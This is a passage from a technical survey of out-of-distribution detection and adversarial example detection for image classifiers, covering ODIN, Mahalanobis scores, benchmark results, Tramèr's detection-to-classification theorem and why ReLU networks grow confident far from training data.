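The test may have been slightly too easy. Hendrycks and Gimpel count all test images as familiar in one passage and only the correctly classified ones in another. The proportions in their results fit the second description. Leaving out misclassified images makes detection easier, because classifiers tend to be less confident about them. Hendrycks and Gimpel also used confidence to find misclassified images, with AUROCs of 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100.

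### Useful rankings, misleading values

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a digit classifier gives every real digit a confidence above 99.5% and every noise image a confidence between 88% and 94%. A threshold of 99% separates them perfectly, so the AUROC is 100%. But a confidence of 91% on a noise image is still badly misleading, because it suggests the classifier is right about nine times out of ten when no digit is the right answer.

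The threshold has to be set from the scores of familiar images, because the same confidence can be normal for one classifier and suspicious for another. The CIFAR-100 classifier was less confident about scenes than the CIFAR-10 classifier (56% compared with 72%), but its AUROC was lower. It had 100 classes to choose from, so it was presumably less confident about familiar images too, which made a low score less unusual.

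Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, explain the misleading values with conditional probability. A softmax probability assumes that the image belongs to one of the known classes:

$$p(y \mid \text{known}, x) = \frac{p(y, \text{known} \mid x)}{p(\text{known} \mid x)}$$

If a picture has a 10% chance of showing any known class and a 9% chance of showing a cat, the classifier should report 0.09 / 0.10 = 90% for "cat". That is the correct probability of a cat if the picture shows a known class, but the picture probably shows none of them. Ordinary training uses only images of known classes, so the network has no examples from which to learn the 10%.

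### The evidence cited for false confidence

In 2017 Liang and colleagues improved on the baseline with a method called ODIN (Out-of-Distribution detector for Neural networks). They opened with the claim that networks are confident about irrelevant inputs, citing Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper and the original papers on adversarial examples and universal perturbations.

Only Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper measured confidence on irrelevant inputs; the two perturbation papers altered images of known classes instead. Its results support the claim, but average confidence ranged from 56% to 92%, so "high confidence" describes some combinations of classifier and input much better than others. Goodfellow et al.'s noise experiments would have been better evidence than either perturbation paper, but Liang and colleagues did not cite them for this claim. Their sentence also cites Nguyen et al.'s fooling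 images, which do support what it says about unrecognisable inputs.

Later in their paper, Liang and colleagues cite the two perturbation papers for a claim those papers support, that small perturbations of familiar images can change a network's scores significantly. ODIN uses this effect. But Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) still make the looser citation in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, where they include universal perturbations among their evidence for confident errors on unfamiliar inputs.

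### Dividing the logits by a temperature

ODIN changes the confidence score in two ways. It first divides every logit by a number $T$, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Ordinary softmax has a temperature of 1. Liang and colleagues mostly used 1,000, which makes the probabilities almost equal. The class with the largest logit still has the highest probability, so no predicted label changes, but the order of the images by confidence can change. The table shows this for two invented images and a three-class classifier.

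| Image | Logits for dog, cat, truck | Confidence at $T=1$ | Average lead of top logit | Score at $T=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dog | 10, 8, 0 | 88.1% | 6 | 33.47% |
| Unfamiliar object | 4, 0, 0 | 96.5% | 4 | 33.42% |

At a temperature of 1, the dog gets the lower score because "cat" is a close second. The unfamiliar object has no close second, so its confidence is high even though its top logit is only 4. At a temperature of 1,000, the order reverses. With $N$ classes, the score is then approximately

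$$S \approx \frac{1}{N-(N-1)\,U_1/T}$$

where $U_1$ is the average lead of the top logit over all the others. The dog's average lead is (2 + 10) / 2 = 6, compared with 4 for the unfamiliar object.

Liang and colleagues found this pattern in a real network. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, the dog logit was close to the cat logit but far above those for vehicles. For an unfamiliar image, one logit was large and the rest were similar. Raising the temperature above about 100 brought little benefit, because the average lead already determined the ranking by then. A fixed temperature also cannot prevent false confidence far from the training data, where the logits can keep growing.

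### The adversarial step in reverse

ODIN's other change is to alter the image slightly before scoring it:

1. Run the network on the image and note the predicted label.
2. Compute the gradient of that label's log-score with respect to every colour value.
3. Move every value by ε in the direction that raises the score.
4. Run the network on the altered image and flag the input if its score is below the threshold.

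The altered image is

$$\tilde{x} = x + ε\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\right)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label. Liang and colleagues adapted this from the fast gradient sign method, which moves an image in the direction that makes the correct label less likely. ODIN makes the predicted label more likely, so it does not need to know the correct one. If it accepts the input, the classifier's answer for the original image stands.

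For most CIFAR-10 tests on one network, the best ε was 0.0014. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, this is about a third of the smallest step an image file can record, and less than a twentieth of the usual 8/255 limit for attacks.

The step raises almost every image's score, so it helps only if familiar images gain more. For a small ε,

$$\log S(\tilde{x}) \approx \log S(x) + ε\,\|\nabla_x \log S(x)\|_1$$

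The last term adds up the sizes of the gradient's entries, one for each colour value. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar CIFAR-sized image both score 80% at a temperature of 1, chosen to keep the numbers readable. The gradient's entries have an average size of 0.03 for the familiar image and 0.01 for the unfamiliar one, so over 3,072 colour values they add up to about 92 and 31. With ε at 0.0014, the log-scores rise by 0.129 and 0.043, which brings the scores to 91% and 83.5%, so a threshold of 90% now separates the two images.

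Liang and colleagues measured such gradients on networks trained on CIFAR-10. Among images with the same score, familiar ones tended to have larger gradients than unfamiliar ones. The researchers did not explain why training has this effect. An attacker can also lower the score more easily when the gradient is large, so these networks tended to be more sensitive around familiar images than around equally scored unfamiliar ones. ODIN thus uses sensitivity to perturbations as a sign that an input is familiar.

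A newer detector called PRO seems to rely on the opposite pattern. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) describes PRO as taking several steps that lower the confidence, with a larger drop for unfamiliar inputs. Both findings can be true because Liang and colleagues compared images with equal scores, whereas familiar images usually start with higher scores. In a two-class network at a temperature of 1, the gradient of the log-confidence is $(1-p)$ times the gradient of the gap between the logits, where $p$ is the confidence. That factor is 0.001 at 99.9% confidence and 0.4 at 60%. A familiar image that starts near certainty may therefore lose little confidence at first, even if its logits change quickly.

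### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN with scenes from the LSUN collection and with TinyImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs in 200 classes. They either cut out a patch the size of a CIFAR image or shrank the whole picture to that size. The table gives the FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted, for DenseNet, a convolutional network.

| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10: confidence | CIFAR-10: ODIN | CIFAR-100: confidence | CIFAR-100: ODIN |
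|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% | 67.8% | 17.3% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 40.8% | 7.5% | 82.2% | 44.3% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.7% | 69.4% | 17.6% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 33.6% | 3.8% | 83.3% | 44.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 12.3% | 0.0% | 95.4% | 0.2% |
| The other CIFAR collection | 57.1% | 47.2% | 81.8% | 81.4% |

The best-known result is the fall from 34.7% to 4.3% on cropped TinyImageNet images, but the gain depended on the network. With a Wide ResNet, another convolutional design, the fall on the same test was from 38.9% to 23.4%.

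On CIFAR-100, ODIN still accepted about 44% of the shrunken photographs. It did better on crops, which Liang and colleagues found were statistically less like CIFAR-100 images. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, which is close to CIFAR-100 in style, ODIN made almost no difference. In a similar test, the team trained DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as unfamiliar images, and ODIN lowered the FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

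### Tuning on unfamiliar images

To choose ODIN's temperature and step size, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection, tried ten temperatures and 21 step sizes, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95. They then tested ODIN on the remaining images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for these detectors, lists ODIN among methods tuned on test samples. The tuning images were actually separate from the test images, but they came from the same collection. Someone who installs a detector in a car has no such sample of the unfamiliar images it will receive.

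Liang and colleagues addressed this concern in an appendix by tuning ODIN on one collection and testing it on another. When they tested a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 on cropped TinyImageNet images, settings from five of the six other collections gave the same FPR95 of 4.3%, and those from cropped LSUN scenes gave 6.6%. Settings transferred less well to cropped LSUN scenes, where those from the other collections raised the FPR95 from 8.1% to 13.8%. The best step size for these scenes was zero, so altering the image did not help.

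Hsu and colleagues set ODIN's parameters without using unfamiliar images. They fixed the temperature at 1,000 and chose the step size that most increased the average score of familiar images. On CIFAR-10, with shrunken TinyImageNet images as the unfamiliar set, this version had an FPR95 of 48.1%, compared with 7.6% for ODIN tuned with unfamiliar images and 52.6% for plain confidence. Its AUROC was slightly lower than that of plain confidence. Part of the loss may come from trying only six step sizes. On CIFAR-100, this version reduced the FPR95 from 77.7% to 40.6% on the same kind of images.

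They also tested new classes separately from changes in appearance, which ODIN's original tests had mostly mixed together. They trained a classifier on photographs of 173 kinds of object. On photographs of 172 other kinds, untuned ODIN had an AUROC of 69.9%, below the 75.1% for plain confidence. On quick drawings of the original 173 kinds, ODIN reached 96.4%, compared with 78.8% for plain confidence. ODIN's advantage therefore came from recognising an unfamiliar style, even when the classifier had a correct label for the object. That ability is less important than recognising new classes if the detector is meant to catch unknown objects.

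### Confidence and ODIN on current benchmarks

OpenOOD v1.5 tunes detectors on unfamiliar images whose classes do not appear in the test. It also divides unfamiliar images into near-OOD images, which are hard to tell from familiar ones, and far-OOD images, which are easier. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains other everyday objects and the far group contains digits, textures and scenes. *RankOOD* (2026) compares about 35 detectors on this kind of test. The table gives AUROCs for confidence and ODIN. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

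| Trained on | Near: confidence | Near: ODIN | Far: confidence | Far: ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 82.9% | 90.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 79.9% | 77.8% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 80.3% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

Confidence beats ODIN on near-OOD images in all three cases. Averaged over the three, it ranks fifth of the 22 detectors that work on an already trained network, within about half a point of the best, while ODIN ranks eleventh. On far-OOD images, ODIN ranks eleventh and confidence twelfth, about three points behind the best. Among methods that leave the network unchanged, a decade of work has therefore improved little on confidence, the simplest score, for near-OOD images, which are the hardest inputs. Training on additional unfamiliar images helps more in some settings, and one such method reaches 94.8% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10.

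How well unfamiliar inputs are detected depends as much on the network as on the detector. *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026) tested three ImageNet networks on five collections of unfamiliar images. ODIN raised the average AUROC from 82.7% to 87.4% for one network and from 80.7% to 86.7% for another, but lowered it from 82.5% to 78.4% for the third. Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of one ImageNet network that differed only in their training. No detector was best on all of them, and confidence ranked low on average.

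Krumpl and colleagues also found that confidence was much worse at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones when the network had misclassified the familiar images. Its AUROC was 90.7% for correctly classified familiar images and 67.7% for misclassified ones. The AUROC of a detector based on distances between the network's internal features fell less, from 89.1% to 84.0%. Low confidence often means that a familiar image is hard to classify, so a detector that relies on confidence will flag many difficult familiar images along with the unfamiliar ones.

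### When perturbing an input adds information

ODIN's second step is useful only if an image's response to a perturbation adds information to its original scores. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied this question with six mild edits instead of a gradient step: a rotation of two degrees, small changes in brightness and contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is high if the predicted label stays the same after the edits and the confidence barely changes.

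The score was mostly redundant for finding mistakes on ordinary images. On 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, it had an average AUROC of 81.9%, compared with 87.6% for plain confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Kalita and Singh trace this to a simple inequality. Let $m$ be the top logit's lead over the runner-up and $\Delta$ the change that an edit makes to the list of logits. The label can change only if

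$$m \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

An image with a lead of 4 therefore keeps its label unless an edit moves the logits by at least 4 / √2 ≈ 2.8. If edits move every image's logits by about 2, images with a lead of 4 keep their labels, and only those with leads below about 2√2 ≈ 2.8 can change. Checking which labels change then gives a rough measure of the lead, which can be calculated directly from the original output.

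Consistency adds information only if correct and incorrect predictions with the same original logits respond differently to the edits. To test this, Kalita and Singh grouped images by lead and checked whether the size of the logit change predicted mistakes within each group. The average AUROC was 51.5%, where chance is 50%.

The result was different on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, which distorted the original confidence. On these images, the consistency score beat the logit lead by 5 to 11 points. The response to blur alone reached an AUROC of 87.8%, compared with 75.3% for the logit lead, probably because blur removes some of the noise and so exposes labels that depended on it. But combining consistency with confidence helped substantially only when Kalita and Singh trained on labelled examples of noisy images. When they trained on ordinary images alone, the gain was less than one point.

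Consistency also helped separate ordinary images from images attacked with PGD. With perturbations limited to 2/255, its AUROC was 83%, compared with 37% for confidence. Confidence did worse than chance because the attack produced wrong labels with very high confidence. Attackers who know about a detector can design perturbations to evade it, so this result does not show that detection by consistency is secure.

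Consistency was not generally better than confidence at detecting natural unfamiliar images. On 14 CIFAR-10 networks, confidence had an AUROC of 89.0% on photographs of house numbers and 85.3% on CIFAR-100 images, compared with 84.1% and 84.4% for consistency. A version of consistency that used only the noise edit did better on house numbers, at 91.0%, but not on CIFAR-100.

Kalita and Singh did not test ODIN, whose gradient step differs for every image, but their reasoning also applies to it. ODIN can improve on the original logits only where familiar and unfamiliar images with the same logits respond differently to the step. Liang et al.'s gradient measurements suggest such a difference on their datasets, although they matched images by a single score rather than the full list of logits.

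## 2017 to 2022: can adversarial examples be detected as unfamiliar inputs?

Low confidence is a poor warning sign of an attack, because an attack can make a classifier nearly certain of a wrong label. From 2017, researchers tried instead to detect adversarial examples as unfamiliar inputs. Natural photographs lie on the data manifold, a thin part of the space of possible images. If adversarial perturbations push images off this manifold, a test for unfamiliarity should catch attacks as well as unknown objects. Inputs unlike the training data would then explain both instability and false confidence.

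### On and off the manifold

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, proposed that adversarial examples fool classifiers mainly because they are improbable under the training distribution. They compared this to training a network on handwritten digits and testing it on photographs of house numbers. To estimate how probable an image is, they used PixelCNN, a model that goes through the image's colour values in order and predicts each from the ones before it. Multiplying the predictions gives a probability for the whole image:

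$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

They then ranked each new image against the $N$ training images:

$$p\text{-value} = \frac{1 + \text{number of training images no more probable than } x}{N+1}$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If 499 of them are no more probable than the new image, the p-value is 500 / 50,001, or about 1%. A detector that flags everything below 5% would flag this image, along with about 5% of ordinary ones.

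Adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255 systematically lowered the probability that PixelCNN assigned to CIFAR-10 images, although PixelCNN used no information about the classifier or the attacks. The effect was clearest for attacks that make larger changes, such as FGSM, and weaker for DeepFool. But random noise also made images less probable without harming accuracy to the same extent, so leaving the training distribution is not enough to explain a wrong label.

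Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the hypothesis on a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating each letter. For every adversarial example, they searched for the closest image that the same font and letter could produce. The closest image was almost always the original test image, so the perturbation had moved the image away from the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold near each image from its 50 nearest neighbours.

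Even random noise should be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. With the font and letter fixed, the generator has six adjustable parameters, while an image has 784 pixels, so on average only 6/784 of a random perturbation's squared length, less than 1%, lies along the six-dimensional surface. The result supports the claim that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but it does not explain why their directions are more harmful than others.

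Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. They changed the parameters from which a generator produces an image, rather than the pixels, to find images that the classifier gets wrong even though the original label is still the most probable. For the artificial letters, the results were shifted or rotated versions of the original. For real images, the team had to train generators to approximate the manifold. Some of the resulting changes were meaningful, such as an "8" without its tail or a pullover without its collar, but the generators were not accurate enough to keep every image on the true manifold, and they were least accurate for photographs of faces.

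These on-manifold examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. They also became rarer as Stutz and colleagues added training data and the test error fell, whereas the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. The researchers concluded that on-manifold examples are the classifier's usual mistakes, found by deliberate search. A perfect test for unfamiliarity would accept them, because they are plausible images of known classes.

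An imperfect test can also miss images that a better one would flag. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) reports that a PixelCNN detector, set to flag 1% of ordinary images, caught none of the adversarial examples made with knowledge of the detector. It also reports that these examples could be more probable under the PixelCNN model than the original photographs.

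### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured familiarity inside the classifier instead of in the pixels. Their detector uses the activations $\phi(x)$ of the layer just before the logits. It computes the average activations $\hat\mu_c$ of the training images in each class $c$, and a covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that records how activations typically vary around those averages. The score is

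$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\big(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} \big(\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)$$

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. Suppose a layer has two unrelated activations with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and a class average of (0, 0). An image at (4, 0) is two standard deviations from the average, so its squared distance is 4² / 2² = 4. An image at (0, 2) is closer in ordinary distance but four standard deviations away, so its squared distance is 2² / 0.5² = 16, and the detector scores it as less familiar.

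This score falls as the activations move away from every class average, whereas softmax confidence can approach 100% far from the training data. The method assumes that the activations for each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. If these distributions share one covariance matrix, the resulting class probabilities have exactly the softmax form, but a network can end in a softmax without having Gaussian activations. In support of the assumption, Lee and colleagues found that assigning each image to the nearest class by this distance was about as accurate as the original classifier.

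The full method makes two additions to the basic formula. The first, as in ODIN, changes the input slightly to raise its score before the final measurement. The second adds up scores from several layers, using weights fitted to examples of familiar images and of the inputs to be detected. On a CIFAR-10 network, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the basic formula had an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 67.5% for confidence and 13.5% for ODIN. Both additions together lowered the formula's FPR95 to 3.6%.

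The same method also detected attacks on this network. The table shows AUROCs with layer weights fitted to examples of the attack being tested and with weights fitted only to FGSM examples.

| Attack | Fitted to the same attack | Fitted to FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Repeated small FGSM steps | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| DeepFool | 91.6% | 78.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack | 95.8% | 93.9% |

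These results used one score to detect both unknown objects and attacks, but the fitted weights differed between the two tasks, so the best figures come from separately tuned detectors. When Lee and colleagues fitted the weights to FGSM examples instead of unfamiliar images, the FPR95 on house numbers rose from 3.6% to 24.2%. For a CIFAR-100 network it rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. The attacks were also designed to fool only the classifier, not the detector.

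### Ten detectors against informed attackers

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven recent papers. Some used a second network to recognise adversarial examples, and others used statistical tests on the images or on the classifier's activations. Six were significantly less effective than their designers believed, even against attackers unaware of the detector. All ten failed against attacks adapted to them. Five made the classifier no harder to fool, three helped slightly, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, the altered images looked the same as the originals.

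Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. An attack designed only to fool the classifier may leave a statistical trace because nothing in its search discourages one. A detector that learns to recognise this trace has learned a property of the attack rather than of adversarial examples in general. Success against a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a detector works. The finding does not refute the off-manifold hypothesis, since an image can be unlike any natural photograph and still pass a particular test.

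### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

The failure of ten detectors did not rule out that another could succeed. Tramèr (2021) gave a more general reason for doubt in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proved that a detector robust to perturbations of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2.

In this theorem, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε on an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ if it meets two conditions:

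- it accepts the unaltered image $x$ and labels it $y$;
- for every image within ε of $x$, it either gives the label $y$ or rejects the image.

The first condition rules out a detector that is safe only because it rejects every image. A classifier cannot reject an image, so to be robust at ε/2 it must give the label $y$ to every image within ε/2 of $x$.

The new classifier uses the detector as follows:

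1. Run the detector on the input $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts it, return its label.
2. If not, search all images within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust at ε = 8/255 on a photograph $x$ of a ship. An attacker changes each colour value by at most 4/255 to produce $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the label must be "ship", because $\hat{x}$ is within 8/255 of $x$.

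If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search covers every image within 4/255 of it. It must succeed, because the original photograph is one of those images and the detector accepts it. The classifier does not know which image is the original, and it may find a different accepted image $x'$ first. But by the triangle inequality,

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{4}{255} + \frac{4}{255} = \frac{8}{255}$$

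where $d$ is the distance between two images. A red value of 120, for example, might be 124 after the attack and anything from 120 to 128 in $x'$, so it is never more than eight steps from where it began. The detector gives no wrong label within 8/255 of $x$, so the label of $x'$ is also "ship".

The argument works for every image on which the detector is robust, and for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. So if the detector is not robust at ε on a share β of images, the classifier fails at ε/2 on at most that share. The classifier also loses no accuracy on unaltered images, because it returns the detector's label whenever the detector accepts the input.

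Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

Conversely, one can turn a classifier robust at 4/255 into a detector robust at 8/255 by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled image within 4/255 of it. Suppose an attacker changes the ship image by up to 8/255 and the detector accepts the altered image as a cat. Then every image within 4/255 of the altered image is also labelled "cat", including the one halfway back to the original. But the halfway image is also within 4/255 of the original, so the robust classifier labels it "ship", which is a contradiction. The drawback is that this detector also rejects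 unaltered images on which the classifier is not robust.

### What the theorem implies for published detectors

The search can be too slow to finish. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a limit of 4/255 allows nine whole-number settings for most of them. That leaves up to $9^{3072}$, or about $10^{2931}$, images to check. A shortcut might find an accepted image sooner, but it isn't guaranteed to.

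The theorem is still useful for checking published claims, because the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power. For example, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images but do much worse on attacked test images. If data is the limit, a detector that implies a far more robust classifier, even a very slow one, would be a major breakthrough.

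Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Many papers gave only error rates, so he estimated robust accuracy by subtracting from 100% the share of unaltered images that the classifier got wrong, the share of unaltered images that the detector flagged, and the share of attacked images that the detector missed. This estimate is cautious because it may subtract the same image twice. It also assumes that no attack would be stronger than those in each paper, as a claim of general robustness would require.

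The claims for 12 of the 14 implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. Lee et al.'s results implied a robust accuracy of at least 81% for their detector against perturbations of 20/255 on CIFAR-10. By the theorem, that gives a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, where the best existing one had 59%. Even in 2026, the highest-ranked CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of only 73.7% at the easier limit of 8/255. Raghuram and colleagues (2021) claimed that their MNIST detector was robust to perturbations larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, which would usually let an attacker replace one digit with another.

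Detectors with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem much better. On CIFAR-10, one such detector has a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at a distance of 8/255, and a classifier with guarantees has 39% at 4/255. When both distances are doubled, the detector has 32% at 16/255 and the classifier has 33% at 8/255.

The theorem does not prove that any of the 12 claims is false, or that robust detection is impossible. Unlimited computation may make much more robust classifiers possible, and nobody has shown otherwise. It is also unknown whether a fast version of the construction exists, though Tramèr thinks it unlikely with this approach. The proof does not cover adversarial patches, which can change the pixels in a small area by any amount, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not obey the triangle inequality. The proof also concerns only images close to familiar ones, so a detector could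 reliably flag photographs of unknown objects without implying anything about robust classification.

### Whether to flag a perturbed familiar image

Tramèr's definition allows a detector either to reject a perturbed ship or to label it correctly, but tests of OOD detection usually count one of these responses as an error. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) describes two lines of work. In "robust OOD detection", the detector should accept a perturbed ship because it is still a ship. In "unified robustness", one method should protect the classifier from both attacks and unknown objects, and it may flag the perturbed ship to do so.

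Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a detector should accept attacked familiar images, because treating them as unfamiliar is incorrect and causes needless alarms. Their method trains the network on attacked images so that it can still tell them from unknown objects. Flagging attacked images would also let anyone who can add a faint pattern to a road sign force a car to hand control to its driver.

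The argument for flagging adversarial examples is that the classifier's label is probably wrong. Song and colleagues took this view, assuming that no prediction outside the training distribution is reliable. Karunanayake and colleagues add that one defence is simpler to build and maintain than two.

One side wants the detector to check whether the picture shows a known class, and the other wants it to check whether the classifier's label can be trusted. A perturbed picture of a ship that the classifier labels "cat" does show a known class, but its label is wrong. Accepting a perturbed picture is safe only if the classifier labels it correctly, which even the most robust classifiers often fail to do. Until that improves, there is good reason to flag the ship in a system that acts on labels, but a detector that accepts it is still correct that the picture shows a known class.

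### Sixteen detectors on attacked images

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) accept that a perturbed familiar image remains familiar, but score detectors on whether they flag it. They tested 16 detectors that work on an already trained network, using attacks aimed only at the classifier. The table gives AUROCs for five of the detectors on an ImageNet network, with a limit of 4/255 for PGD and FGSM. "Relative Mahalanobis" is a later variant of Lee et al.'s method.

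| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD on one patch, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 4.1% | 70.5% | 60.8% | 22.2% |
| ODIN | 0.9% | 72.6% | 65.5% | 15.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.7% | 68.4% | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.95% | 52.9% | 49.2% | 90.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.2% | 73.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% |

Against PGD, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 6%, far worse than chance. They nearly always rated attacked images as more familiar than real photographs. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which can drive the score of a wrong class very high. DeepFool stops near the decision boundary, where confidence is low, so the same detectors did somewhat better than chance against it.

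Reversing the rule to flag images that seem too familiar would catch most PGD examples, but it would miss most DeepFool examples and accept the unknown objects that these detectors were built to flag. The Mahalanobis detector has a similar weakness. It detects PGD examples almost perfectly but does no better than chance against FGSM and DeepFool. Lorenz and colleagues judged all 16 detectors inadequate, although they had not tested attacks aimed at the detectors themselves.

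### A detector based on Stein operators

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, try to detect only the changes that matter to the classifier. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label, and $p(x)$ the training distribution. Their score starts from a Stein operator, a formula whose average over the training distribution is zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_p\, g(x) = \Delta g(x) + \nabla \log p(x) \cdot \nabla g(x)$$

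The term $\nabla \log p(x)$ points in the direction in which images become more probable. It can be estimated with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The gradient $\nabla g(x)$ points in the direction in which the classifier's output $g$ rises fastest, and $\Delta g(x)$, the sum of the second derivatives of $g$, measures how $g$ curves.

A one-dimensional example shows why the average is zero. If $p$ is the standard normal distribution, the slope of $\log p$ is $-x$. For $g(x) = x^2$, the first derivative is $2x$ and the second is 2, so the formula gives $2 - 2x^2$. Since $x^2$ averages 1 under this distribution, the expression averages zero. But at $x = 3$ it is $-16$, a sign that the input is unusual. If $g$ were constant, the result would be zero everywhere, because changing the input would not change the output.

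When Kozyra and Reinert shifted MNIST digits, accuracy was not affected and the score stayed near zero. Rotating the digits did affect accuracy, and the score grew. This fits the view that a detector should measure whether the predicted label can be trusted.

The method had modest success at detecting attacks. On CIFAR-10, its average AUROC against FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack was 61.4%, the highest of ten methods, but its FPR95 was 86.5%. For ImageNet, Kozyra and Reinert dropped the curvature term, which took too much computation to estimate, and combined the responses of many classes. The table compares this version with four other detectors. SCOPED also uses a diffusion model.

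| Detector | Attacks: AUROC | Attacks: FPR95 | Unfamiliar images: AUROC | Unfamiliar images: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 25.4% | 95.5% | 86.6% | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 67.9% | 74.5% | 92.6% | 17.5% |
| ViM | 37.6% | 92.0% | 94.3% | 16.3% |
| SCOPED | 78.7% | 63.7% | 47.9% | 73.1% |
| TASTE, many classes | 77.4% | 57.0% | 84.9% | 45.3% |

TASTE had the best overall averages, which give attacks two thirds of the weight and unfamiliar images one third. With equal weights, the Mahalanobis detector would have a better (lower) FPR95 than TASTE, at 46.0% compared with 51.2%.

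## 2018 to 2023: proof that confidence rises far from the training data

The attacks and detectors of 2017 and 2018 mostly concerned images very close to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues had also argued that nearly linear networks should become more confident far from it, but their only evidence was experiments with noise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the claim for almost every network that uses the ReLU activation function.

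### Why ReLU networks are piecewise affine

An affine function multiplies its input by fixed weights and adds a constant. Each hidden layer of a ReLU network applies an affine function and then replaces negative values with zero. For a given image, every hidden unit is therefore either on, with its value unchanged, or off, with a value of zero. As long as the same units stay on, the network is a chain of affine functions, which is itself affine:

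$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

The matrix $V$ has one row of weights per class, and $a$ has one constant per class. Both change when a unit switches on or off.

Suppose a network has a single input $x$ and two hidden units, max(0, $x-1$) and max(0, $x-3$), and its logit is twice the first unit minus 1.5 times the second. The logit is 0 until $x$ reaches 1, then rises with a slope of 2 until $x$ reaches 3. Beyond that, the slope is always 0.5 because neither unit switches on or off again.

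With thousands of inputs, the images that share one pattern of active units form a region with flat sides, called a polytope. The region is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The number of regions is finite because a finite set of units has only so many possible patterns. Convolutional layers, residual connections and pooling also give piecewise affine functions, so this description fits most convolutional image classifiers.

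### The theorem and its proof

Hein and colleagues multiply an image $x$ by a growing number α. The points $αx$ form a ray that starts at the origin, where every colour value is zero.

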